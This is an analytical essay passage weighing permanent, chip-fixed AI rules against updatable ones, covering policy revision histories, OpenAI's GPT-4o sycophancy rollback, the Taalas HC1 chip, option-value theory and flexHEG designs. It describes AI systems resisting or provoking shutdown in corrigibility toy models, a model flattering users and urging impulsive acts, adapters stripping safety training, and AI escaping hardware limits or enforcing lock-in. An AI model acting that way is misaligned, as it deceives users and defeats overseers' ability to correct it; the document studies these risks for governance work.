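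| Anthropic's constitution | 9 May 2023 | March 2024 (one principle added); January 2026 (complete rewrite) | 22 months |
| US reporting threshold, 10²⁶ operations | 30 October 2023 | Revoked on 20 January 2025 | 15 months |
| EU threshold for "systemic risk", 10²⁵ operations | 1 August 2024 | None known | 28 months so far |

The median gap between versions was 72 days for the Model Spec and about 44 days for the scaling policy. The averages were longer, at 129 and 128 days, because each document went through long periods without changes. The scaling policy did not change for its first 13 months, but Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

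These counts exaggerate how often a chip would need correcting, because many of the revisions fixed wording or dealt with matters that no chip would enforce, such as how many employees may read an unedited risk report. Following a single threshold is fairer.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research first appeared in October 2024. The company split it in two in March 2025 and rewrote it in February 2026. Readers then pointed out that the new wording, about AI doubling the rate of progress, could mean either that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning. In its example, if computing power and better algorithms together normally improve AI by a factor of 9 in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, an improvement of about 81 times (9 × 9).

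By July another problem had emerged. Suppose progress continues at 9 times a year but would have slowed to 3 times without AI tools (the 3 is invented). AI has then doubled the rate compared with progress without the tools, since two years at 3 times a year give 3 × 3 = 9, but overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic is well resourced and only had to write the rule down, but it had needed three attempts at this one definition in less than five months.

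### Why the rules changed

Some revisions corrected mistakes. Anthropic's first scaling policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this pushed its teams to test often rather than well, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to as long as six months. It disclosed that it had missed the old deadline by three days, and said the delay had given its staff time to improve the tests. A chip that stopped working after a missed deadline would have penalised them for taking that time.

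In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Reaching it had automatically required stronger safeguards, but Anthropic concluded that the level of ability it had first considered did not justify them. OpenAI also extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm in October 2025 to cover signs of delusions and mania. In August 2026, it removed outdated guidance for models older than its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer.

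Other revisions dealt with new uses of AI. In September 2025 OpenAI added principles for agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes a yearly revision of the company's rules for customers. Most of the changes clarify existing rules, but Anthropic also added controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own.

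OpenAI has added to even the AI rules it treats as absolute, which a designer might consider first when choosing rules to make permanent. It calls these "root" rules, and neither customers nor users can override them in a conversation. OpenAI created the root level only in September 2025, when it renamed its top level of authority and moved it above the level it had previously shared. Six weeks later, it added a root-level section to discourage users from becoming isolated or emotionally dependent on a model.

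Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) mainly changed the policy's purpose. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

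Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. A critic could reply that the company had loosened a promise as it became harder to keep. The May 2025 revision raises the same suspicion. Eight days before releasing its first model under one of its security standards, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the main threats at that level did not depend on insiders stealing the model, which may well be right. But when an organisation can rewrite the rules that bind it, outsiders find it hard to tell whether it is correcting a rule or avoiding it. A permanent rule would remove that doubt, but it would also have kept the three-month deadline.

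President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the whole order for political reasons on his first day back in office, without arguing that the threshold was wrong. California put the same threshold into a state law in September 2025. If manufacturers had built the federal requirement into chips in 2023, the chips would have kept enforcing it after the federal government stopped collecting the reports.

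The EU's threshold has lasted longest without a known change. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce serious risks, unless it persuades the European Commission that the model does not present them. The Commission can change the number as technology improves. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model above the threshold, and by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. A threshold can therefore go unchanged for years even if it is no longer right. The EU can tolerate an imperfect number partly because developers can argue with officials about individual models, which would not be possible if the threshold were fixed in a chip.

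### How long AI chips stay in use

Technology companies choose the period over which they spread the cost of their servers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used six years since 2023. In 2025, Meta lengthened the period for most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened it for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI.

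Those figures are open to dispute, because a longer estimate raises a company's reported profit. The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that two to three years would be more realistic for AI chips. Around the same time, Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said the company still had seven- and eight-year-old AI chips in full use. The two claims are compatible, since a chip can stop being competitive for the most demanding work long before its owner stops using it.

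If a chip lasts five and a half years and the companies keep revising their rules at the average pace so far, the Model Spec and the scaling policy would each be revised about 16 times during the chip's life. Even on Burry's lowest estimate of chip life, each would be revised five or six times. The pace may slow as the rules mature, but for the scaling policy it had not slowed in 2026.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

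Revising a document does not change a model that has already learned to behave badly. To correct the behavior, the developer has to change the model or what surrounds it, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April and finished the next day. In its notes for 25 April, OpenAI described the new version as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users found it absurdly agreeable. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had flattered people and had also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

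In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The new version had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

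In its early analysis, OpenAI partly blamed a change in training. The company had begun to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which seems to have weakened another part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it also measured whether people liked the answers.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It announced the reversal on Tuesday 29 April, four days after the update reached everyone. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements looked good.

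The Model Spec had included a rule against sycophancy since February. The rule was right, but training had failed to make the model follow it. This is closer to an enforcement flaw than to a wrong rule, although nobody had been trying to get around the rule.

OpenAI has reversed smaller changes since then. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. In February 2026 it restored a setting that controls how long GPT-5.2 thinks about hard questions, after accidentally lowering it in January. Both problems were discovered only after release.

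These corrections were quick because OpenAI runs its models on computers it controls. Users did not have to install anything, and OpenAI still had the earlier version. A developer that publishes its weights for download has much less control because it cannot make anyone delete the old file, but users can still replace it.

Better testing would reduce the need for reversals but is unlikely to eliminate it soon. Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model can therefore behave well in situations that resemble its training and tests, but badly in others that users find later.

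### Taalas's HC1, a chip with one model

In February 2026 Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, announced the HC1, a chip whose weights nobody can replace. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, says the chip generates 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user, which is fast enough to produce a 500-token answer in about 0.03 seconds. Bajic says this is nearly ten times the speed of the best alternatives, with a tenth of the power use. Taalas measured the HC1's performance itself.

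An ordinary AI chip is slower than Taalas's HC1 because it keeps the model's weights in separate memory and has to fetch them repeatedly. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* explains that the HC1 stores the weights in read-only memory among the circuits that use them. A single transistor both stores a weight and multiplies by it. The chip also has a smaller writable memory for the current conversation and for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's output.

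An adapter adds to a layer's output without changing the layer's original weights. Each layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by a large grid of weights *W*. With an adapter, the chip calculates *Wx* + *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are two much thinner grids. One typical grid in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, a common size, the adapter adds 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as *W* has. It can shift the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions.

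An adapter of this size can change a model's tone, train it for a specialised task or make it refuse some kinds of request. *Taalas HC1*, a technical newsletter article, says a skilled developer could do a great deal this way, even with an old model. But the adapter cannot turn the model into just any other model, and any errors in *W* remain.

To change *W* itself, Taalas has to make a new chip. It redesigns only two of the chip's metal layers, so it can go from a finished model to working cards in about two months. That is very fast for a new chip, but roughly 15 times as long as OpenAI took to withdraw the GPT-4o update. Somebody then has to replace every card. A data centre could do this in stages, but the owner of a hearing aid or smart glasses would probably have to buy a new device.

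Models also go out of date. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, dates the HC1's model to July 2024, 19 months before the chip appeared. OpenAI's release notes show that GPT-4.5 and o3 each lasted 16 months in ChatGPT, o4-mini ten months and GPT-4.1 nine. Customers who need the best available model would outgrow a fixed chip long before the end of a server's normal life. Fixed chips suit products where an older model stays good enough for years.

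Taalas plans to put larger models on its chips. The Next Platform reports that its next generation of chips should hold up to 20 billion weights each, and that a few tens of them together could hold a model with trillions. Bajic planned to have a leading large model running on that generation by the winter. AMD (2026), one of the largest makers of AI chips, announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. AMD plans to build the technology into its AI accelerators and to develop systems that combine it with its programmable Instinct chips. The purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of which depends on later conditions, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026).

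### What fixed weights protect against

Fixed weights have safety advantages. An intruder who takes over a server can normally replace the model or alter it in small ways that are hard to notice. Nobody can do this to weights in read-only memory without physically altering the chip. This also protects against dishonest employees and against an AI system that tries to change itself. Anthropic treats unauthorised changes to highly capable models as a serious risk, and recommends that developers guard against such changes even by their most senior staff.

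Models fixed in chips are also harder to spread. *AI baked into silicon*, an essay on the technology's consequences, points out that millions of people can copy a downloaded model, whereas anyone who wants to misuse a model on a chip has to obtain the chip. It also suggests that a country could export chips containing one approved model for running public services. This would be a very strong limit on use, because the buyer could not run a different model on them, such as one built for military purposes. Unlike a cap on training, the limit would work without anyone having to identify what kind of work the owner was doing.

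The adapter memory weakens these protections. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used adapters to remove most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. The result shows that a small addition can undo a model's safety training without changing the original weights. They used ordinary hardware, however, and nobody is known to have tried this on an HC1.

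A manufacturer could leave out the adapter memory, but it would lose a way to correct the model. It could instead require a valid signature on every adapter, as secure boot does for firmware, and would then have to protect the signing key. Taalas's announcement does not mention any check on who supplies an adapter.

### Correcting behaviour around a fixed model

If the GPT-4o update had been built into chips like the HC1, OpenAI could still have made its first correction, the new system prompt, on Sunday night. It could not have made the second, restoring the previous weights, because the chips would not have contained them. The table shows what an operator could still change.

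| Part | Location | What a correction requires |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Read-only memory on the chip | A new chip after about two months, and somebody to replace the card |
| Adapter | Writable memory on the chip | Training and loading a new adapter |
| Instructions to the model | Text that accompanies each request | Editing the text |
| Filters on requests and answers | Software outside the model | An ordinary update |

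An adapter could probably reduce a general habit such as flattery. But the adapter would need its own training, and Lindsey's warning applies to that training too, so the habit might return in untested situations. The correction would also be optional. This kind of writable memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so somebody has to reload the adapter after each restart, and an owner who preferred the original behaviour could leave it out.

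Filters can work even when the model doesn't follow its rules. Anthropic describes using separate, smaller AI models to check requests and answers as they pass, and retraining them regularly as people find new ways to misuse Claude. An operator could put similar filters around an HC1 and update them as often as it liked. They would work best for easily recognisable content, such as instructions for making a weapon. Flattery is harder to filter, because the same supportive answer may be fine in one conversation and harmful in another. A filter also has to keep up with a chip that finishes an answer in a few hundredths of a second, or users will lose much of the speed they paid for.

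The operator also has to be willing to use filters. If Taalas or AMD runs the chips and sells access to them, it can add filters, keep records and cut off a customer. Once a chip is in a device someone else owns, the maker may be unable to do any of this. *AI baked into silicon* compares that situation to a model whose weights anyone can download, except that the chip's owner cannot install a corrected version.

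Fixing Llama 3.1 8B in silicon adds little danger. Meta published the weights in 2024, so faulty copies already could not be recalled, and the model is small and offers limited help to anyone planning serious harm. *AI baked into silicon* puts more emphasis on the risk of cheap chips producing disinformation in bulk. The danger would be greater if companies fixed much more capable models in silicon, as Taalas planned.

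No public safety test of the HC1 is known. Taalas's announcement gives figures for speed, cost and power but no safety results. Meta tested the original Llama 3.1 for safety, but Taalas had to round the weights heavily to fit them on the chip, storing each in 3 or 6 bits. Bajic acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse. The rounding may also change which requests the model refuses, so Meta's results may not hold for the chip.

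Outsiders could check, because Taalas offers a public chatbot that runs on the HC1. It would be better to test before manufacture. The chip's calculations are fully digital, so a company should be able to run the same rounded weights on ordinary hardware first and see nearly the same behaviour. OpenAI's own tests missed what was wrong with GPT-4o, and the company recognised it after two days of public use. A company planning to build a model permanently into silicon could therefore serve the rounded version to real users for some months and correct any problems they found. The longer it waited, the older the model would be when the chip went on sale.

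## Theory: the value of correction and the value of commitment

In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value delaying an irreversible step. They were thinking about building on forests and wild land that nobody could restore afterward, but the same reasoning applies to fixing a model in silicon.

### What an irreversible choice gives up

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. Nobody knew how much people would value the forests in future, so a planner might take the average of the likely values and build if the road was worth more. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. They may learn a few years later that the forests were worth far more than the average, but by then it is too late to save them. If they had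 waited and learned that the forests were worth less, they could still have built the road.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) similarly argued in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* that an efficient policy will generally place some restrictions on activities with uncertain environmental costs.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) sets out the argument as a choice over two periods. A decision-maker can take an irreversible step now or wait, and learns something relevant between the two periods. A chip maker faces this choice if it sells chips with a rule in signed firmware and can later burn a fuse that makes the rule permanent.

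In an invented example, permanence is worth 1 unit in the first year because nobody can tamper with the rule. Over the following years, it is worth 10 units if the rule is right, which has a 70% chance, and does 15 units of harm if the rule is wrong. Burning the fuse now is worth 1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 3.5 units on average. That is better than never burning it, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours burning it now. But a maker that waits a year and learns whether the rule is right will burn the fuse only if it is, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 units on average.

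Traeger divides the value of waiting into two parts. The first is worth 2.5 units and comes from being able to burn the fuse in the second year, even if the maker learns nothing. The other 4.5 units, called the quasi-option value, come from learning, because the maker avoids a 30% chance of losing 15. Burning the fuse now makes sense only if it is worth more than both parts together. In this example, the first year of protection from tampering would have to be worth more than 4.5 units instead of 1.

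A maker that puts the rule in ROM cannot wait like this, because it has to decide before it manufactures the first chip.

The argument has limits. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption even over time. The original result is strongest for all-or-nothing steps such as burning a fuse. The theory gives less definite advice about how strict to make a cap, because that is a matter of degree.

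If a developer trains a dangerous model and people copy it, nobody can recall the copies. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports limiting such training early, before anyone is sure how dangerous it is. It also counts against making the limit permanent, since officials will learn more about where the limit should be. A cap that officials could update, but that nobody could easily remove, would address both concerns.

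### Why Ulysses had himself tied to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this story the standard example of precommitment. By his definition, as Verbeek states it, people precommit when they act now to remove some of the options they would otherwise have later.

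Removing options cannot help a person who would choose well anyway. Ulysses gains from being tied to the mast because he expects to choose badly otherwise. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of Elster's book on constraints, lists several reasons to expect this. Passion may overwhelm people, their preferences may change, or they may be inconsistent over time, as when somebody plans every month to save money and then spends it. People can protect themselves by removing an option, making it more expensive, delaying it or avoiding information about it.

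The main difference between Henry's planner and Ulysses is that the planner expects to know more later, while Ulysses expects to be under the influence of the song. Whoever controls a rule on AI chips could be in both positions at once. After three years, officials will know much more about which models are dangerous, but they may also be under pressure from a company that wants the limit lifted, or afraid that a rival country is getting ahead.

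*Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) traces the comparison between Ulysses and constitutions back to Spinoza, who praised laws "so firmly established that even the king himself cannot repeal them". Spinoza's example was the Persian kings in the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, which is an odd choice because the law in that chapter is a mistake. Jealous officials persuade King Darius to sign an irrevocable decree that for thirty days nobody may pray to anyone but him. They know that Daniel, whom the king trusts, will break it. Darius spends the rest of the day looking for a way to save Daniel, finds none and has him thrown to the lions, and Daniel survives only by a miracle.

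The officials used permanence to trap someone else, which Elster came to think is common in politics. His *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster calls the remark too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions as self-binding. He adds that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. A permanent rule on AI chips would mostly bind others too, since the governments and manufacturers that wrote it would not be the chips' only owners, and some owners would never have agreed to it.

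The US Constitution contained an unamendable rule of this kind, but with an end date. Until 1808, it barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people and barred any amendment that would change this. The framers had protected a terrible rule from correction for twenty years, but the protection expired, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could.

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people's lives today. He still defends constitutions, partly because settled procedures let later generations argue and decide without first agreeing on how to do so. This argument supports making procedures hard to change more than it supports making any particular policy hard to change.

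Ulysses also needed the ropes only until the ship had passed the Sirens, and then his crew untied him. Nobody can remove a rule from ROM in the same way. Elster's milder devices, cost and delay, would suit a chip better if the worry is a temporary panic or a single corrupt official. The designer could make every change wait ninety days or require approval from several parties. Neither would stop a government that kept trying to remove the rule for years and could outlast the delay, so full permanence is most useful against that kind of threat.

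### AI systems that accept correction

Unlike the Paris forest, an AI system that chooses its own actions might resist a change of plan. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. The paper argues that programmers are less likely to specify goals perfectly at the first attempt as those goals become more complex. A system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, because having a different goal would be worse by the standard of its current one.

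Soares and colleagues list four minimum requirements for a corrigible system. It tolerates attempts to change it or switch it off, and preferably helps with them. It doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

Their mathematics shows why adding an off switch is not enough. In a simplified version with invented figures, a system scores 10 for finishing its work, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press its shutdown button first. The system can give up 1 point of its work score to reduce that chance to 10%. If shutting down scores 0, it averages 5 by leaving the button alone and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 by interfering, so it interferes. If a programmer instead gives 20 points for shutting down, the system can gain by provoking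 a press. When giving up 1 point of its work score raises the chance of a press to 90%, it averages 18.9 by doing so and 15 by leaving the button alone, so it might misbehave on purpose to get the button pressed.

If both outcomes score 10, the system gains nothing from interfering either way, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues examined several refinements and found none that met all their requirements.

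*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that is trying to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human stops every bad action. Leaving the off switch in the human's hands is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once.

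This is the same argument as Henry's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. In their case, the information is the human's decision.

The case for waiting weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human decides wrongly a fraction *q* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q*, so the robot should still wait as long as *q* is below 40%. A robot that was 95% sure the action was good would get 9 by acting immediately and 9.5 − 10*q* by waiting, so it should ignore a human who was wrong more than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn designers that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use.

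Later work has found more conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result assumes a system already trying to serve the human, and that building such a system is an unsolved problem. It proposes a method meant to work with any goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable the switch. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), other researchers have shown that even a system with the right goal may resist shutdown if it knows something the human does not.

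A rule in ROM may not hold against an AI system that is trying to get round it. Soares and colleagues thought it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system more capable than its designers might find a way past limits that seemed solid to them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that nobody has demonstrated an architecture that would hold against a superintelligent system. The flaws already found in boot ROMs make this a reasonable worry. A hardware limit could still be useful as a second barrier in case training fails.

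A boot ROM has no goals and does not resist correction, but people still cannot correct it. The last of the four requirements, that people remain able to correct the system, applies to chips almost unchanged. A designer who followed it would make that ability permanent and leave the safety rule itself open to change.

### Lock-in

Philosophers and AI researchers use "lock-in" for a much larger version of the same problem, in which one generation's choices determine how society develops for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the future becomes locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less so afterwards.

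The essay describes how a dominant power could lock in a constitution using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. The rulers would build an AGI with the goal of enforcing the constitution, then give it authority over police and military machines. They would store copies in several places. From time to time they would reload the original, which would serve much the same purpose as a boot ROM, to check that its successors had not drifted.

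*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the danger with hypothetical AI systems trained in the 1960s. Many people at the time would have seen nothing wrong with the moral views those systems learned. Testing them then would not have helped, because the testers would have shared those views.

A rule in a chip is much less dangerous than this because the chip wears out. But Forethought describes how a short period of control can grow into a long one. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then those twenty to secure forty more. A rule that kept competitors from building advanced AI for five years might give those who wrote it enough of a lead to put the same rule into every later chip.

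Updates don't remove this risk. Forethought points out that society can be locked in even when its rulers could change course, if they never will. The holder of a signing key could keep an obsolete rule for decades, or tighten it against rivals. The essay also gives an argument for locking some values in, which is that leaving them open might seem reckless to anyone who fears that a fascist regime will one day replace them. But fascists could use the same argument for their own values, so it doesn't help anyone decide which values to protect.

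### Whether a rule that only forbids is safe when it is wrong

Some advocates of permanent rules accept all this and still prefer a system with safe but permanent errors to one that can be updated in unsafe ways. They would put a short list of prohibitions in unchangeable firmware that could veto anything the software proposes. Because the firmware could only block actions, they argue, no attacker could use it as a weapon, and at worst the system would fail to help.

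This is true only if blocking an action leaves people no worse off. For example, a chip might refuse to run programs that search software for security flaws, because criminals use them. Criminals with older chips will keep searching, but a hospital whose data centre has the new chips can't look for the same flaws first, so the rule makes the hospital easier to attack.

A prohibition can also block a repair. Suppose a widely used model turns out to give dangerous medical advice, and training a corrected version would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A cap of 10²⁶ operations on training would prevent the developer from making the correction, while people could still run the faulty model because its training has already finished.

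Stopping can also do damage. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites work by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt that requires a shutdown not to cause harm, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that different circumstances may call for different shutdown behaviour. Whoever writes a permanent rule would have to foresee those circumstances before the chip was made.

A wrong rule is reasonably safe if people can do without the blocked activity or do it somewhere else, and if stopping it halfway breaks nothing. The altitude limit in GPS receivers mostly passes this test, since a hobbyist whose weather balloon stops reporting its position loses some data and can buy a different receiver. A cap on AI training would pass for some owners and fail for others. These conditions don't help if the rule is too loose. An outdated cap that lets dangerous models through is unsafe, and it may be worse than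 no cap if officials still rely on it.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model can show how these considerations trade off. All its figures are invented.

A rule is right when the chip is sold and becomes wrong at a constant rate *p* a year. The chance that it is still right after *t* years is e⁻ᵖᵗ. If nobody can change it, it stays wrong for the rest of the chip's life of *T* years. Adding up the chance of being wrong at each moment gives the average time that the chip spends under a wrong rule:

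*T* − (1 − e⁻ᵖᵀ)/*p* years

With *p* = 0.2 and *T* = 5, this is 5 − 0.632/0.2 = 1.84 years.

If officials can update the rule, they correct each mistake in three months. They can expect about *pT* = 1 mistake over the chip's five-year life, so the chip spends about 0.25 years under a wrong rule. But there is also a 5% chance each year that someone abuses the update channel, such as a thief or a government using the signing key to delete a good rule, which gives an expected 0.25 abuses over the five years.

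On average, the permanent rule prevents 0.25 abuses but adds 1.59 years under a wrong rule. It is therefore the better choice only if one abuse does more harm than 1.59/0.25 = 6.4 years under the wrong rule. If *p* is only 0.02, the permanent rule is wrong for 0.24 years on average and the updatable one for 0.025, so the break-even figure falls to about 0.9 years. The table gives this figure for other rates.

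| Rate at which the rule becomes wrong | 1% yearly chance of abuse | 5% yearly chance of abuse | 20% yearly chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year | 4.3 years | 0.9 years | 0.2 years |
| 0.1 a year | 18.8 years | 3.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.2 a year | 31.8 years | 6.4 years | 1.6 years |

Permanence works best when the rule rarely needs to change and the update channel can't be trusted. A rate of 0.2, or one necessary change every five years on average, looks low compared with how often AI companies have revised their own rules, though many of those revisions only changed wording. A longer hardware life also favours updates. Over ten years with *p* = 0.2, the expected number of abuses doubles, but the time under a wrong permanent rule roughly triples to 5.7 years, so the break-even figure rises from 6.4 to about 10.

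The calculation so far assumes that the chip enforces its rule perfectly. Suppose that somebody finds a bypass at a rate of 0.1 a year. By the same formula, owners can evade a permanent rule for 1.07 years of the chip's five on average, compared with about 0.13 years if the manufacturer can issue a repair within three months. If a year of open evasion does as much harm as a year under a wrong rule, the break-even figure rises from 6.4 to about 10 years for the less stable rule, and from 0.9 to 4.6 for the stable one. (This counts some harm twice, because evading a rule that is already wrong may do little damage.)

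The second increase matters more, because it means that even a rule that rarely goes out of date is a weaker candidate for permanence if the code enforcing it may be flawed. But if owners who benefit from a bypass can refuse the repair, both chips stay open to evasion and the figures fall back towards 6.4 and 0.9.

### Shared failures, catastrophes and disputed changes

Averages don't show whether failures affect a few chips or all of them at once. At 5% a year, the chance of at least one abuse in five years is about 22%. If every chip trusts the same key, an attacker therefore has a 22% chance of being able to change the rule on all of them. With ten groups of chips and ten independent keys, an attacker would probably reach two of the groups over that time, but would have less than a one in three million chance of reaching all ten. A permanent rule shared by every chip also fails on all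 of them together, and with *p* = 0.2 the chance of this happening within five years is 63%.

The model also measures harm in years of living with the wrong rule, which makes little sense if one abuse could lead to a catastrophe. If a thief lifts a cap for a month and trains an AI model that kills a great many people, 6.4 years of inconvenience to weather services is trivial by comparison. But this doesn't settle the matter in favour of permanence, because a permanent rule could allow the same catastrophe if it has become too loose or somebody has bypassed it. If one abuse in fifty leads to a catastrophe, and each year under a wrong rule carries a 0.5% risk of one, then abuse adds a 0.5% risk over the chip's life, while the extra 1.59 years under the wrong rule add about 0.8%. When the possible loss is this large, the decision depends almost entirely on which of two small probabilities is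 larger, and nobody can estimate either well.

Finally, the calculation assumes that everybody agrees when a rule has become wrong. Pelc (2026) begins *Ulysses Unbound*, a lecture on self-binding in politics, with a question he asks his students about how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, they have an order he gave beforehand, and they know the stretch of sea where he will be out of his mind. An engineer whom officials ask to relax a cap on AI training has no such guide to whether the officials have learned something or given in to pressure.

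The same difficulty arises with AI systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible system, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody, including people with malicious aims. An update channel that accepts any valid signature is submissive, because it would obey someone who had stolen a signing key. When parties with a legitimate claim to give instructions disagree, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats the choice between them as partly a question of governance, which engineering cannot settle.

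This kind of disagreement changes the break-even figure. Suppose a government deletes a chip's training cap once in five years. Someone who thinks the cap was obsolete would count this as a correction, set *p* at 0.2, and find that permanence is better only if an abuse is worse than 6.4 years under the wrong rule. Someone who thinks the cap was right would count the deletion as an abuse. They might set *p* at 0.02 and the yearly chance of abuse at 25%, which would make their break-even figure about two months under the wrong rule.

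## Design proposals and expert judgement on AI chips

Several research groups have designed AI chips, or additions to them, that would let people correct a rule without allowing the holder of a single signing key to change it alone. The designs differ in what can be changed after manufacture and who must agree to a change.

The most detailed proposal is flexHEG. ARIA, a UK government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned three linked reports on it, published in April 2025. In the first, Petrie and colleagues say they are confident that some version is technically feasible, though early ones may have weaker security and simpler rules.

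### A second processor beside the AI chip

A flexHEG device puts an AI chip and a smaller "guarantee processor" inside one sealed enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt or block it. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the device's secret keys. Designers can also build this circuit to destroy the AI chip by blowing many fuses.

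A false alarm would then be an unfixable error in a single chip. At an invented rate of one false alarm a year per thousand chips, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year even if no one attacked them.

The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), explains how guarantee processors could count training operations across many chips. Each processor keeps a list with an entry for each chip that contributed to the data it holds. A chip sends this list with its data, and the receiver keeps the higher figure for each entry. For example, chip A might perform 2,000 operations and send the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept only a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With separate entries, it gets 2,000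 for A and 1,000 for B, the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

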